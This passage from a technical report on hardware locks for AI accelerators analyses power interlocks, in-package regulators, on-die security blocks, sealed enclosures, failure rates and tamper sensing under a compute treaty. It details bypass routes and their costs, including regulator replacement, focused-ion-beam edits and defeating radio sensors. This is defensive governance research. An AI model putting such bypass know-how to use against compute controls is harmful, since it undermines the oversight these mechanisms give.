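Design cost hardly matters for a large fleet, since even a fivefold increase adds less than three percentage points. The cost per unit and the losses matter much more, so a designer who wants to make the bypass expensive should focus on making each conversion slow and likely to ruin the chip.

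The value of the accelerators varies widely as well. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. With eight GPUs per server, that is about $10,000 per GPU, and the base-case bypass would cost 17 per cent of their value. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports black-market prices of up to $1.1 million for Blackwell hardware. If that is the price of an eight-GPU server, the bypass would cost little more than 1 per cent. Scarcity makes a bypass more attractive, and an agreement that limits the supply of accelerators would make them scarcer.

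Destroyed chips are a loss to a covert violator, which could otherwise have kept using the accelerators for permitted work. An overt violator that has already lost consent has accelerators that do nothing, so if it ruins one, it loses only the work it put into that unit. In the base case, the surviving accelerators would be worth more than the $170 million until about 94 per cent of the chips had been destroyed, so ordinary repair losses would not discourage such an owner.

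Fleet size gives the lock some value against smaller owners. With the base-case costs and no losses, a bypass pays for itself only above about 700 accelerators:

$20 million / ($30,000 − $1,500) ≈ 702

This protection disappears if one party pays for the design and sells finished boards to everyone else. The buyer of a $142 RTX 4090 kit pays only a tiny share of its design cost. An agreement would therefore have to stop people from trading unlocked boards, as well as stop individual violations.

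Petrie and Aarne guess that adding security hardware should raise the cost of accelerators by only 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, or 5 per cent where regulations require it. The base-case bypass also costs about 5 per cent as much as the accelerator. Their standard is that a bypass should cost most actors more than they gain from it, and an interlock that depends on the regulator alone falls far short of that.

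Installation time adds little protection. At one hour per accelerator, 100 technicians would need 125 eight-hour days for the whole fleet. Existing repair companies could begin the work. If a dozen of them each converted 500 accelerators a month, the highest repair rate Reuters reported, the fleet would take about 17 months.

Designing the board, ordering parts and testing prototypes would probably take longer than installation, perhaps a year or more. However, a state could do all of this before openly breaking an agreement, using a few accelerators for tests and keeping the finished boards in storage. The lock would then delay the state only by the weeks or months that installation takes.

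## Moving the regulator or the switch inside the chip package

Replacing an accelerator's core regulator is affordable because a technician can reach it on the board. Chip makers are now moving the regulator closer to the transistors to save energy. Whether this helps an interlock depends on how close the last point of control is to the transistors and whether it requires the verification module's approval to supply power.

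### Regulators beside and beneath the package

Most accelerators still have their regulators beside the package. According to Zahner and colleagues, this layout costs less than the alternatives, engineers understand it well, and it leaves the other side of the board free. An owner can escape an interlock on these regulators only by replacing them or moving the package to a new board.

In vertical power delivery, the regulator sits on the underside of the board, directly below the package, and current flows up through the board into the chip. Electronic Design's *Multiphase Power Module Supplies AI from Beneath the Board* (2026) describes an Infineon module built for this position. It measures 10 by 9 by 5 mm, contains four converters and delivers a peak of 280 A, so eight could supply 2,240 A. Infineon says that vertical delivery can cut the losses between regulator and processor by up to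 85 per cent.

A regulator in this position is harder to replace. A technician has to solder directly beneath the most valuable part of the accelerator and fit the replacement into a space a few millimetres high. The replacement also needs cooling from below, but most cold plates cool only the top. Zahner and colleagues add that vertical delivery has no standard yet, so the owner would have to match one manufacturer's layout.

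These difficulties make a bypass harder but don't prevent it, because the chip still accepts any suitable supply and the modules are commercial parts. An owner who designs a new board could probably also put the regulators back beside the package and accept more heat or a lower power limit.

### Regulators inside the package

An integrated voltage regulator combines the switching transistors, coils and capacitors in one thin component. It switches ten million times a second or more, at least ten times as often as a typical board regulator, so it handles less energy in each cycle and can use much smaller coils and capacitors. Some newer designs use capacitors without coils. Manufacturers can mount these regulators under the board, but the smallest also fit inside the package, beside or beneath the die. This shortens the path from the regulator to the die, which Yue and colleagues describe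 as a change from a "last inch" problem to a "last millimeter" problem.

Designers move the regulator into the package to improve efficiency. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), a white paper from Intel's chip-manufacturing business, compares two GPUs with regulators on the board. Delivering 1,000 W to the first takes 1,252 W, of which 89 W is lost as heat in the path between the regulator and the chip. Delivering 5,000 W to the second takes 8,301 W, of which 2,222 W is lost in that path, about 25 times as much. If the last voltage conversion happens inside the package, the power can cross most of the path at a higher voltage and a lower current, which reduces the heat lost.

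Intel has sold processors with integrated regulators for more than a decade. In the first version, the switches and controller were on the processor die and the coils were in the package. Integrated regulators for AI accelerators are only now reaching the market. Marvell, which designs custom AI chips for other companies, has introduced a regulator for use inside the package, according to Converge Digest's *Chip Level Voltage Regulation from Marvell Targets AI Power Bottlenecks*. Marvell also plans to offer regulators from the start-up Empower that can go under, beside or inside the package.

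Empower says up to 50 of its regulators can together supply 3,000 A from a 3.3 V input. Electronic Design's *Integrated Voltage Regulators Help Pull Heat Out of Processors* reports that the company demonstrated 16 of them at a 2026 trade conference, delivering close to 1,000 A at 0.75 V. Empower had raised $140 million and was preparing for mass production in late 2025, according to Electronic Design's *Chip Startup Empower Secures $140 Million to Address AI Power Boom* (2025).

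Several competitors are at a similar stage or earlier. I-Connect007's *Ferric Launches New Integrated Voltage Regulator for AI and High-Performance Processors* (2025) describes a 160 A regulator with 35.5 mm² of silicon, small enough for a processor package. The start-up Claros announced in June 2026 that it was working with Samsung to launch high-volume production, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Claros and Samsung Foundry Partner to Scale Integrated Voltage Regulators* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *PowerLattice's $86M Bet* (2026) reports that PowerLattice has raised $86 million for a regulator inside the package but has named no customer. Intel's timeline puts "packaged" regulators in the late 2020s.

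Regulators inside the package may not become normal. They produce heat in the most crowded part of the system. At 90 per cent efficiency, a regulator handling 1 kW gives off 100 W. An Empower manager says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Voltage Regulation Moves Into The Package* that keeping the regulator on the board is the most straightforward choice where possible.

### Why an integrated regulator may weaken the interlock

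These companies advertise lower losses, smaller parts and faster response, not control over who may run the chip. Any owner can start an integrated regulator that has no authenticated control input by supplying its input voltage and setting its control pins correctly.

Such a regulator would even make a bypass easier, because it stays with the chip when the owner moves the package to a new board. Without it, the new board must supply an 1,800 W accelerator with 2,250 A at 0.8 V. If the package contains a regulator that takes 3.3 V, the board must supply only about 545 A, or about 600 A if the regulator is 90 per cent efficient. The regulator also handles most of the sudden load changes, which are among the hardest problems for an outside designer. The industry may therefore be removing the main obstacle to building a replacement supply.

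If the regulator inside the package starts only after a valid permission, replacing the board would not bypass the control. Without permission, the regulator would stay off whatever power the new board supplied. Zahner and colleagues note that a processor can control a regulator inside its package, although the processor's designers have to build in the control system. That system could also check the permission.

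The owner would also struggle to feed the core directly from outside. The package's power contacts would lead to the regulator instead of the die, and the manufacturer would have sized them for a few hundred amperes. The owner would have to open the package and, working next to the die and the memory, replace the regulator or force its control signal. This work would require a specialist laboratory and would probably ruin many accelerators at first. But a laboratory that found a reliable method could repeat it on every accelerator of that model, since each has only one regulator system to defeat.

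### Power switches on the die

The last point where the supply can be interrupted is on the die itself. Many chips save energy by power gating, which cuts the supply to idle blocks. A transistor sits either between the supply and the block (a header switch) or between the block and ground (a footer switch). When the switch opens, almost no current flows through the block, and it loses any data it held.

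Some GPUs already have such switches. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?* confirms that the GPU in NVIDIA's Thor can power-gate its clusters of computing units. Xue and Huang (2025) designed a more detailed scheme in *ReGate* for accelerators similar to Google's TPUs. They found that 30 to 72 per cent of the energy these chips use while busy is static, meaning the circuits draw it whether or not they are computing.

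Xue and Huang tested the control logic on a programmable chip and simulated the energy savings, which averaged 15.5 per cent. An entire computing array can turn on or off in 10 clock cycles, or about 10 nanoseconds at 1 GHz, far faster than any board-level regulator can switch. The scheme would enlarge a TPU by about 3.3 per cent, mostly because of the switches for its on-chip memory, which seems acceptable.

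These switches take their orders from idle detectors and from software, so the owner controls them. For an interlock, the chip would need a second condition that software cannot change:

block has power = (power manager requests it) AND (permission is valid)

A small, permanently powered circuit would send out a random number through the external module and wait for a signed permission, as the module itself did in the earlier scheme. It would check the signature with a public key built into the die and, if it was valid, let the power switches stay closed only until the permission expired.

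The external module now delivers permissions instead of acting as the switch. A false voltage on the board has no effect, because the circuit inside the package responds only to a valid signature, and an owner who removes the module receives no new permissions. If the module only passes messages to and from a distant authority, it needs less protection, because an owner who tampers with it can block permissions but cannot create them. If the module decides on consent and signs permissions itself, its signing key still needs strong protection.

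Chip designers have studied similar locks for years, mainly to prevent piracy. *Logic locking* makes a circuit work correctly only with the right key, and *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) lists removal of the lock and physical attack among the threats that designers must test against. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes an earlier proposal in which a chip checks a public-key signature before unlocking its own circuit. An interlock is more demanding than this proposal because it has to repeat the check for the life of the chip and resist an owner who can take the chip apart.

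A single permission circuit also shares a weakness with the enable wire on the board, because it closes the switches with one internal signal. An attacker could try to hold that signal permanently on with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and adds microscopic connections. This is much harder than soldering a wire, but one successful edit would unlock the chip.

### Thousands of locks instead of one

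The off-switches Petrie proposed in 2025 address this weakness by repeating the lock thousands of times. His security blocks gate essential logic, such as data routing, instead of power. When their permissions run out, the chip still has electricity, but its results are wrong or never arrive. A transistor that passes a data signal can be much smaller than one that carries a block's supply current, so a designer can fit many more of these gates.

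Petrie estimates the size of a block from published circuits. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. A random number generator can use as few as 70 transistors, and the remaining logic is simple, so he puts the total below 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

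An attacker who has to edit thousands of blocks is likely to ruin the chip before finishing. If the edits are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a chip survives n edits with probability pⁿ. The table uses a success rate of 99.9 per cent and one hour of machine time per edit. Both values are illustrative and probably favour the attacker.

| Edits needed per chip | Chips that survive | Machine time for 100,000 chips |
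|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 11 years |
| 100 | 90% | 1,100 years |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 57,000 years |

An owner with 11 machines could unlock the whole fleet in about a year if there were only one power switch. With 10,000 blocks, the owner would need tens of thousands of machines and would destroy nearly every chip. The 10,000-block design is a much stronger obstacle to an overt violator than anything on the board, since it limits both how fast the owner can bypass the control and how many accelerators survive.

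A slightly misplaced cut could also ruin the chip, because the checking and working transistors sit side by side. Petrie points out that the smallest features of advanced chips are too fine for most common ion-beam tools to resolve. But *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) already mentions a commercial instrument with 5 nm precision, so this protection may not last, and the number of edits required is the more dependable defence.

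Extra blocks don't help against a flaw they all share. A stolen signing key, a mistake in the checking logic or a broken signature algorithm could open every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests using several kinds of block, including some with different algorithms and some with no cryptography. In one such design, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly permission reveals 50 of them. After 100 permissions, an attacker would know at most half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to imitate the next permission, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

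An attacker might also find a way to compute that avoids the blocks, so auditors would have to confirm that every important data path passes through several of them. A dishonest manufacturer could leave blocks out or add a back door. Petrie proposes checking for this by taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the approved design.

Each block also needs its own permission. If each signature takes 64 bytes, one renewal for 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 blocks each comes to 64 GB, compared with 20 MB in the earlier example with one permission per accelerator. A courier could still carry 64 GB on a portable drive. A harder problem is that the random numbers have to leave the data centre, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated sites may worry that secret data will leave with the numbers.

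Petrie describes a design but no prototype, and nobody appears to have announced one since. His 0.5 per cent figure comes from counting transistors, not from a finished layout. He expects that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design and that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. The resistance to editing is also untested, because nobody has built such a chip for specialists to attack.

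### The wait for a new chip

Only the accelerator's manufacturer can put a lock on the die, and putting one in the package requires the manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne observe that a factory prints an on-die lock from the same mask, or pattern, as the rest of the chip, so nobody can divert accelerators before the lock goes in. But outsiders find it hard to audit a lock that is spread through a proprietary design, so Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the security logic in separate blocks that the manufacturer can publish.

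| Last point of control | What an owner has to replace or alter | What the manufacturer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator beside the package | The regulator or the board | The board |
| Regulator beneath the package | The same, with less space and harder cooling | The board and its cooling |
| Regulator inside the package, no permission check | Only the board's input supply | The package; this adds no lock |
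| Regulator inside the package, with a permission check | Parts or connections inside the package | The package, and usually the die |
| Power switches on the die, one permission circuit | One or a few connections on the die | The die |
| Thousands of security blocks | Thousands of connections on the die | The die |

Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in mechanisms, counted from when the manufacturer begins active work. If that work began in January 2027, accelerators without the lock would remain useful for frontier development until between late 2030 and late 2034.

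A treaty that limited chip production could lengthen this wait. New accelerators displace old ones quickly only because the world's stock of computing power is growing so fast, and Petrie and Aarne expect the transition to take longer if growth slows. The unlocked accelerators would then stay valuable for longer under the treaty, when controlling them mattered most.

A manufacturer might save some time by putting the permission check in a separate regulator chip inside the package, without changing the compute die. It would still have to redesign and test the package, and an attacker would have fewer connections to defeat than with Petrie's blocks. None of these changes can be made to accelerators already in data centres, so any protection for those has to be added around the finished hardware.

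## What an enclosure has to surround

Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure to protect finished accelerators. The enclosure forms a protected boundary, a closed surface that nobody should be able to open without leaving evidence or triggering a response. Designers have to decide where the boundary goes before they choose its material, because even a very strong boundary is useless in the wrong place.

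### Where the boundary has to run

An owner without permission can power the chip in two ways. One is to turn on the interlock's switch, which requires access to some point between the permission check and the switch. The other is to leave the switch off and feed in power beyond it, which requires access to some point between the switch and the die. (The switch can be any part that interrupts the supply, including a voltage regulator that a control signal keeps off.) The boundary must therefore contain the permission check, the switch, the chip and every point between them where someone could introduce power or a control signal.

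Smaller enclosures leave a gap. If a manufacturer seals only the verification module, the owner can still imitate its consent signal outside the box. If the box also covers the consent wire and the regulator, the regulator's output still crosses exposed circuit board to reach the package, and the owner can connect a different regulator there. Sealing only the package doesn't help unless the package contains a switch.

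Everything upstream of the switch can stay outside the enclosure. An owner who replaces the rack's power supplies gains nothing, because the new supplies feed the same open switch. Using an enclosure also changes which control point is best. A switch on the 50 V input is a poor choice on an exposed board, where an owner can wire a parallel path around it, but inside an enclosure the owner can't reach the switch's downstream side, so the board's existing hot-swap controller could serve as the switch.

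The module can also stay outside if it only delivers signed permissions to a circuit inside that checks them. If the module sends a plain voltage through the wall, the contact on the wall has the same weakness as an exposed enable wire.

A designer has to check that the core would stay unpowered whatever voltage or message the owner applied to any conductor crossing the boundary. An OAM card has 1,376 pins to check, most of which carry data and have no connection to the core supply. The management bus could fail the check because some regulators accept a command to ignore their enable pin. The enclosure would therefore need a filter that blocks such commands.

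Stored energy inside the boundary also counts as a power source. According to NVIDIA, its Vera Rubin racks hold 400 joules per GPU in capacitors to smooth the load. That would run an 1,800 W accelerator for about 0.2 seconds, which is harmless. A backup battery on the chip's side of the switch could run the accelerator for minutes or hours, so batteries and generators have to connect upstream of the switch.

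### The exclusion region in nuclear weapons

US nuclear weapon designers have used a similar boundary since the 1970s. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* describes an "exclusion region", which holds the parts essential to a detonation inside a barrier that blocks energy. An authorised user must be able to send energy in, so the barrier includes a control device called a stronglink. The stronglink blocks energy until it receives a particular pattern of signals, often 24 steps long. Most stronglinks lock permanently after one wrong pattern.

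Designers also had to deal with conductors beyond the switch. In some weapons, the cables to the detonators ran from the unit that held the stronglinks to the explosive package. Plummer and Greenwood explain that stray energy reaching those cables in an accident could have bypassed the stronglinks, so a weapons laboratory developed another stronglink at the detonator. Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011) likewise discusses protecting critical components against "bypass pathways". The conductors between an accelerator's regulator and its chip present the same problem.

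The exclusion region is a precedent for where to put a boundary, but its designers were chiefly concerned with accidents. US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Earlier designers had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and break the circuit. Donnell reports that wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably when tested under such conditions, and Sandia National Laboratories began to design parts that would fail safely.

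Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives the limits that US officials set in 1968. The chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. To meet the accident limit, designers put two independent stronglinks in series, each with at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

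This multiplication is reasonable for a fire or a plane crash if the two stronglinks fail for unrelated reasons, but not when an owner studies both and prepares an attack on each.

Sandia National Laboratories treats security against adversaries as a separate task and designs it to work alongside the physical protection that the military and the weapons agency provide. The armed forces that hold a weapon want its safety barrier to work, whereas an accelerator's enclosure would usually be in the restrained party's own building, without friendly guards.

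### From a package to a whole hall

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a single chip, an accelerator board, a tray, a rack and an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop, because they depend less on the details of each accelerator and can follow standard tray or rack dimensions. However, they have more surface that could contain a flaw, and one breach gives access to more accelerators.

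The table assumes, for illustration, that every breach takes one technician 40 hours and that the owner has 100,000 accelerators. The tray and rack are those of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays.

| Enclosure | What crosses the boundary | Accelerators per breach | Work to open them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Power, data and heat | 1 | 2,000 working years |
| Accelerator board | Supply of about 50 V, data, management signals and heat | 1 | 2,000 working years |
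| Server tray | Supply of about 50 V, data, management signals and coolant | 4 | 500 working years |
| Rack | Building power, network cables and coolant | 72 | 28 working years |
| Hall | Grid power, network cables, coolant, people and spare parts | 100,000 | 40 hours |

A rack's enclosure would have to take 18 times as long to open as a tray's to give the same protection per accelerator. This may be possible, because a rack has room for thicker walls and several layers. But an overt violator with 2,000 technicians could assign one to each of the 1,389 racks and open them all within a week, while opening all the trays would take about three months.

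A boundary at the package meets the rule only if the package contains the switch and the permission check, which current accelerators lack. The smallest enclosure that could work for existing hardware is therefore one around the accelerator board. On an OAM card the regulators already sit beside the chip, so designers would need to add only the permission check and a switch that it controls.

A tray has few openings. According to StorageReview, Vera Rubin trays plug into the rack through blind-mate connectors, which engage as the tray slides in, and the only other connections they need are two coolant hoses. Four GPUs at 1,800 W each draw 144 A at 50 V, which a few ordinary power contacts can carry. The links between GPUs also cross the tray's boundary, at 3.6 TB per second per GPU according to NVIDIA. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne would ideally encrypt data that leaves the boundary,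 including this traffic. A power interlock doesn't inspect the data, so the links can pass through the enclosure wall unchanged.

A sealed rack keeps the same links inside, along with NVIDIA's 5,000 copper cables and nine switch trays. A breach also becomes worth more to the owner. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the older GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, so an owner could afford to spend heavily on opening each one.

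A hall can serve as the boundary only if guards who answer to the other parties control everything that goes in and out. In principle a hall is easy to seal, since it already has walls, locked doors and cameras. For sites that hold valuable models, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for radio shielding, entry vestibules that stop one person from following another in, protected cable routes and shielded racks. But these measures are meant to keep spies away from the owner's models, and they leave the owner in control of the doors. An interlock has to guard against the owner's own staff, who could carry accelerators to another building or bring in a generator. The switch on the grid supply would stop neither.

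### Getting a kilowatt out of a sealed box

Nearly all the electricity that enters an accelerator leaves it as heat. Petrie and Aarne allow for 1,200 W per chip, the figure for NVIDIA's B200, and the newer Rubin needs 1,800 W or more. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to get the heat out: a thin protective layer between the chip and its cold plate, coolant pipes through the enclosure wall, and a sealed coolant loop with a heat exchanger at the boundary.

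The thin layer keeps the cold plate outside, where a technician can replace it without opening anything. But all the heat has to pass through the layer. If P is the heat, d the thickness, k the material's thermal conductivity and A the area, the temperature difference across the layer is:

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

The temperature difference needed to conduct 1,800 W of heat through a layer 0.1 mm thick, with a contact area of 16 cm², depends on the layer's thermal conductivity. An ordinary plastic film, with a conductivity of about 0.2 W per metre per degree, would need a difference of some 560 °C, which is impossible. A filled thermal material with a conductivity of 5 would need 23 °C, and a ceramic such as aluminium nitride, at about 170, would need less than 1 °C.

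NVIDIA supplies its racks with coolant at 45 °C. If the chip has to stay below 85 °C, the temperature difference between die and coolant can be at most 40 °C, and the filled material would account for more than half of that. Ceramic looks workable, although it is brittle and each extra contact surface adds some thermal resistance. The layer also protects only the face of the chip, so the enclosure has to extend around the regulators and under the board.

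Running pipes through the wall requires no new material, because the cold plate can stay inside and work as usual. Water that warms by 10 °C must flow at 2.6 litres a minute to remove 1,800 W from a single accelerator, and at 172 litres a minute for a 120 kW rack. At a flow speed of 1.5 metres per second, the accelerator needs a pipe with a bore of 6 mm, a four-GPU tray one of 12 mm and the rack one of 49 mm. The larger openings would let tools through, so a designer would want to split the flow into many narrow channels. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting the pipe with a barrier that lets liquid through.

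Air cooling needs much larger openings in the enclosure than water cooling, because removing 1,000 W with a 10 °C rise takes about 83 litres of air a second, roughly 3,500 times the volume of water required. Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight line of sight into the enclosure.

With a heat exchanger, coolant circulates inside the enclosure and passes its heat through a metal wall to a second stream outside. No liquid crosses the boundary, so the coolant needs no hole that a tool could fit through. NVIDIA's reference layout already has such an exchanger between the building's water at 41 °C and the rack's coolant at 45 °C, a difference of 4 °C. Adding a second exchanger of similar quality would make the chips run about 4 °C hotter or require cooler water. A sealed loop also puts a pump inside the enclosure, where it is hard to repair. NVIDIA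 says the coolant can last up to ten years in a closed loop with little maintenance.

For a tray, pipes are probably the better choice, because the openings are small and a pump in every tray would mean 25,000 pumps for 100,000 accelerators. An exchanger makes more sense for a rack, because the pipes are wide and there could be a spare pump. Heat therefore rules out some materials but not an enclosure, though the enclosure still needs development. Petrie and Aarne note that existing secure enclosures would need modification to handle so much heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems.

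### How often accelerators fail

An enclosure that nobody may open turns every internal fault into a permanent one. If an accelerator has probability r of failing in a year, and failures are independent, the chance that a group of n has at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At an assumed rate of 5 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent for a group of eight and 97.5 per cent for a group of 72.

Records from large training jobs allow a better estimate of r. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 per cent per GPU per year:

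2.3 × 365 / 8,000 = 0.105

This figure includes software bugs, network faults and maintenance. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, 214 came from the GPU's memory, computing circuits or thermal parts, which gives a rate of 3.3 per cent. Another 122 came from PCIe devices, a category that covers both GPUs and storage drives. Including all 122 raises the rate to 5.2 per cent.

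Meta's earlier failure rate was higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs and attributes 58.7 per cent of them to GPU problems. That is a rate of about 10 per cent per GPU per year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent in IBM's clusters and adds that many cases needed repair by the vendor. If those rates are for servers with eight GPUs, they are equivalent to 3 to 7.5 per cent per GPU per year, which falls between the other figures.

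But an interruption doesn't always require a technician. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from such faults, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 per cent. Applying the ByteDance share to Meta's 5.2 per cent leaves 4 per cent per year. The most favourable combination of these figures gives about 1 per cent and the least favourable about 8 per cent.

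| Accelerators in the enclosure | 1% a year | 4% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 28% |
| 8 | 8% | 28% | 49% |
| 72 | 52% | 95% | 99.8% |

Even 4 per cent may be too high, because a reset or reboot clears many of the faults that survive a simple restart, and an operator can do either without opening the enclosure. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten identifiable GPU failures in 55 days among 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, an annual rate of 13 per cent. NVIDIA's recommended response to all ten error codes was a restart, reset or reboot. Some GPUs do eventually need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 1,168 GPUs in which engineers replaced any GPU that had repeated memory-repair failures.

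Newer accelerators may not be more reliable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory. But newer chips are better at confining such an error to one program, so the hardware stays usable.

Faults also cluster in particular machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If the same machines keep failing, fewer enclosures will contain a fault than the formula predicts. It also makes sense to run accelerators hard for several weeks before sealing them. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that a cluster's daily failure rate fell from 2 to 0.1 per cent after engineers dealt with recurring faults, and warns that repaired machines are more likely to fail again.

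The failure data are another reason to leave out any part the boundary rule doesn't require. In Meta's job, each server averaged about 0.65 hardware-related interruptions a year, of which only 0.26 came from faults clearly inside its GPUs. Some of the rest came from storage drives and network switches or cables. None of these parts can power the chip, so they can stay outside the enclosure, where technicians can replace them freely.

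### Spares or supervised repair

An operator can avoid opening a rack by sealing in more accelerators than the job needs. Suppose a rack of 72 accelerators has to keep at least 64 working, and 4 per cent fail each year. The chance that it still has 64 is 99.8 per cent after one year but only 22 per cent after four, because the average rack has lost about 11 by then. The eight spares also make up 11 per cent of the accelerators purchased. Cui and colleagues estimate that large clusters need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity even with ordinary repairs.

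Failed accelerators are especially disruptive in training. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 32,000-GPU cluster whose GPUs work in tightly linked groups of 64. When one GPU fails, its whole group normally becomes unavailable, so with 0.1 per cent of GPUs out of order, only 94 per cent were usable. The simulation assumed hardware repairs take three to five days. If nobody repaired the racks, 4 per cent of GPUs would be out of order after a year.

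Arfeen and colleagues propose letting a group of GPUs continue training after some fail, for example with 62 of 64. In their simulations this limited the slowdown in training to about 3 per cent even with many failures, or below 1 per cent if the remaining GPUs in the group could draw extra power. Such software would make sealed racks more practical. Petrie and Aarne point out that the network layout matters too. An NVL72 rack, where every GPU connects through central switches, can tolerate a failed chip more easily than Google's grid of TPUs, where data passes from chip to chip.

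The rack's other parts can also fail. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper backplane linking the GPUs in GB200 racks was still unreliable after extensive testing. NVIDIA has designed the Vera Rubin rack so that technicians can replace a switch tray while the rest keeps running, but sealing the rack would remove that advantage.

The alternative is to let the owner remove a faulty enclosure whole and have inspectors open it elsewhere. The time this takes matters more for large enclosures, because the healthy accelerators inside are out of use as well. If a supervised repair takes 30 days and each failure triggers one, the share of the fleet out of use at any time is:

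n × r × 30 / 365

At a failure rate of 4 per cent a year, this comes to 0.3 per cent for single accelerators, 1.3 per cent for trays of four and 24 per cent for racks of 72. Supervised repair therefore suits boards and trays, but a rack has to rely on spares and wait for repair until several accelerators have failed.

Sealing the tray also fits the way data centres already work. NVIDIA says its cable-free design cut the assembly time for a compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. A technician could still swap a sealed tray quickly without opening it, and the faulty tray would go to a workshop that the parties to the agreement run jointly.

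If 4 per cent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, the workshop would handle about 4,000 failures a year, or 11 a day. Scrapping the faulty trays instead would cost about $450 million a year at $30,000 per accelerator, or about 15 per cent of the fleet's value, so the parties would have good reason to pay for inspectors.

Each repair opens the boundary with authorisation, and an owner might report false faults to get trays opened or to remove some accelerators secretly. Inspectors would have to confirm the fault, match every chip to a register and reseal the tray after the repair. They should also destroy any replaced chips, because repair shops can salvage working parts from hardware that its owner has written off.

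## Detecting a bypass and responding to it

An enclosure can be tamper-responsive, with sensors that detect a breach and trigger an immediate response, or tamper-evident, so that a breach leaves signs. Tamper-evident enclosures are cheaper and easier to build, but they only deter owners who mind being caught.

### How an enclosure senses a breach

The simplest sensor is a switch under the lid, which reacts when someone opens the case but not when someone drills through its side. A conductive mesh can cover the whole wall with a long, thin conductor, folded back and forth so closely that a hole wide enough for a tool cuts it or joins two of its tracks. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance, or the capacitance between neighbouring tracks, and raises an alarm when the reading leaves its normal range.

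Meshes suit small devices that don't need repair. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) points out that meshes are hard to manufacture and can't be resealed once opened. Each repair of a sealed accelerator would therefore use up an enclosure, or 4,000 enclosures a year by the earlier estimate.

Staat and colleagues propose radio sensing instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives, and the received signal depends on how the waves bounce off everything in between. The system records a reference measurement in a trusted setting, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm when a measurement differs from the reference by more than a threshold. In an empty metal box, it detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a running server because its fans move and its temperature changes, but the system reliably detected needles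 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over 10 days. After a repair, inspectors could close the case and record a new reference.

A lower detection threshold catches more breaches but causes more false alarms. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested this on a desktop computer with 250 holes in its lid. They set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in their data. With 7 GHz of radio bandwidth, the system detected a 0.3 mm needle at every hole. Such a wide signal can conflict with radio regulations, but with only 20 MHz the system missed 77 per cent of the insertions. The team then added a panel of 64 switchable reflectors inside the case and varied its settings. At the same frequency, the system missed between 36 and 70 per cent of insertions across 50 random settings,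 and the team reports that a well-chosen setting makes the narrow band workable.

The panel also helps against an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the machine and then feeds the receiver a false signal. If the panel's setting changes unpredictably, the attacker can't know which signal to imitate. An interlock would need this protection, because the owner has thousands of identical machines to practise on. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of the original radio system have used only metal probes, and neither team tested a liquid-cooled accelerator tray.

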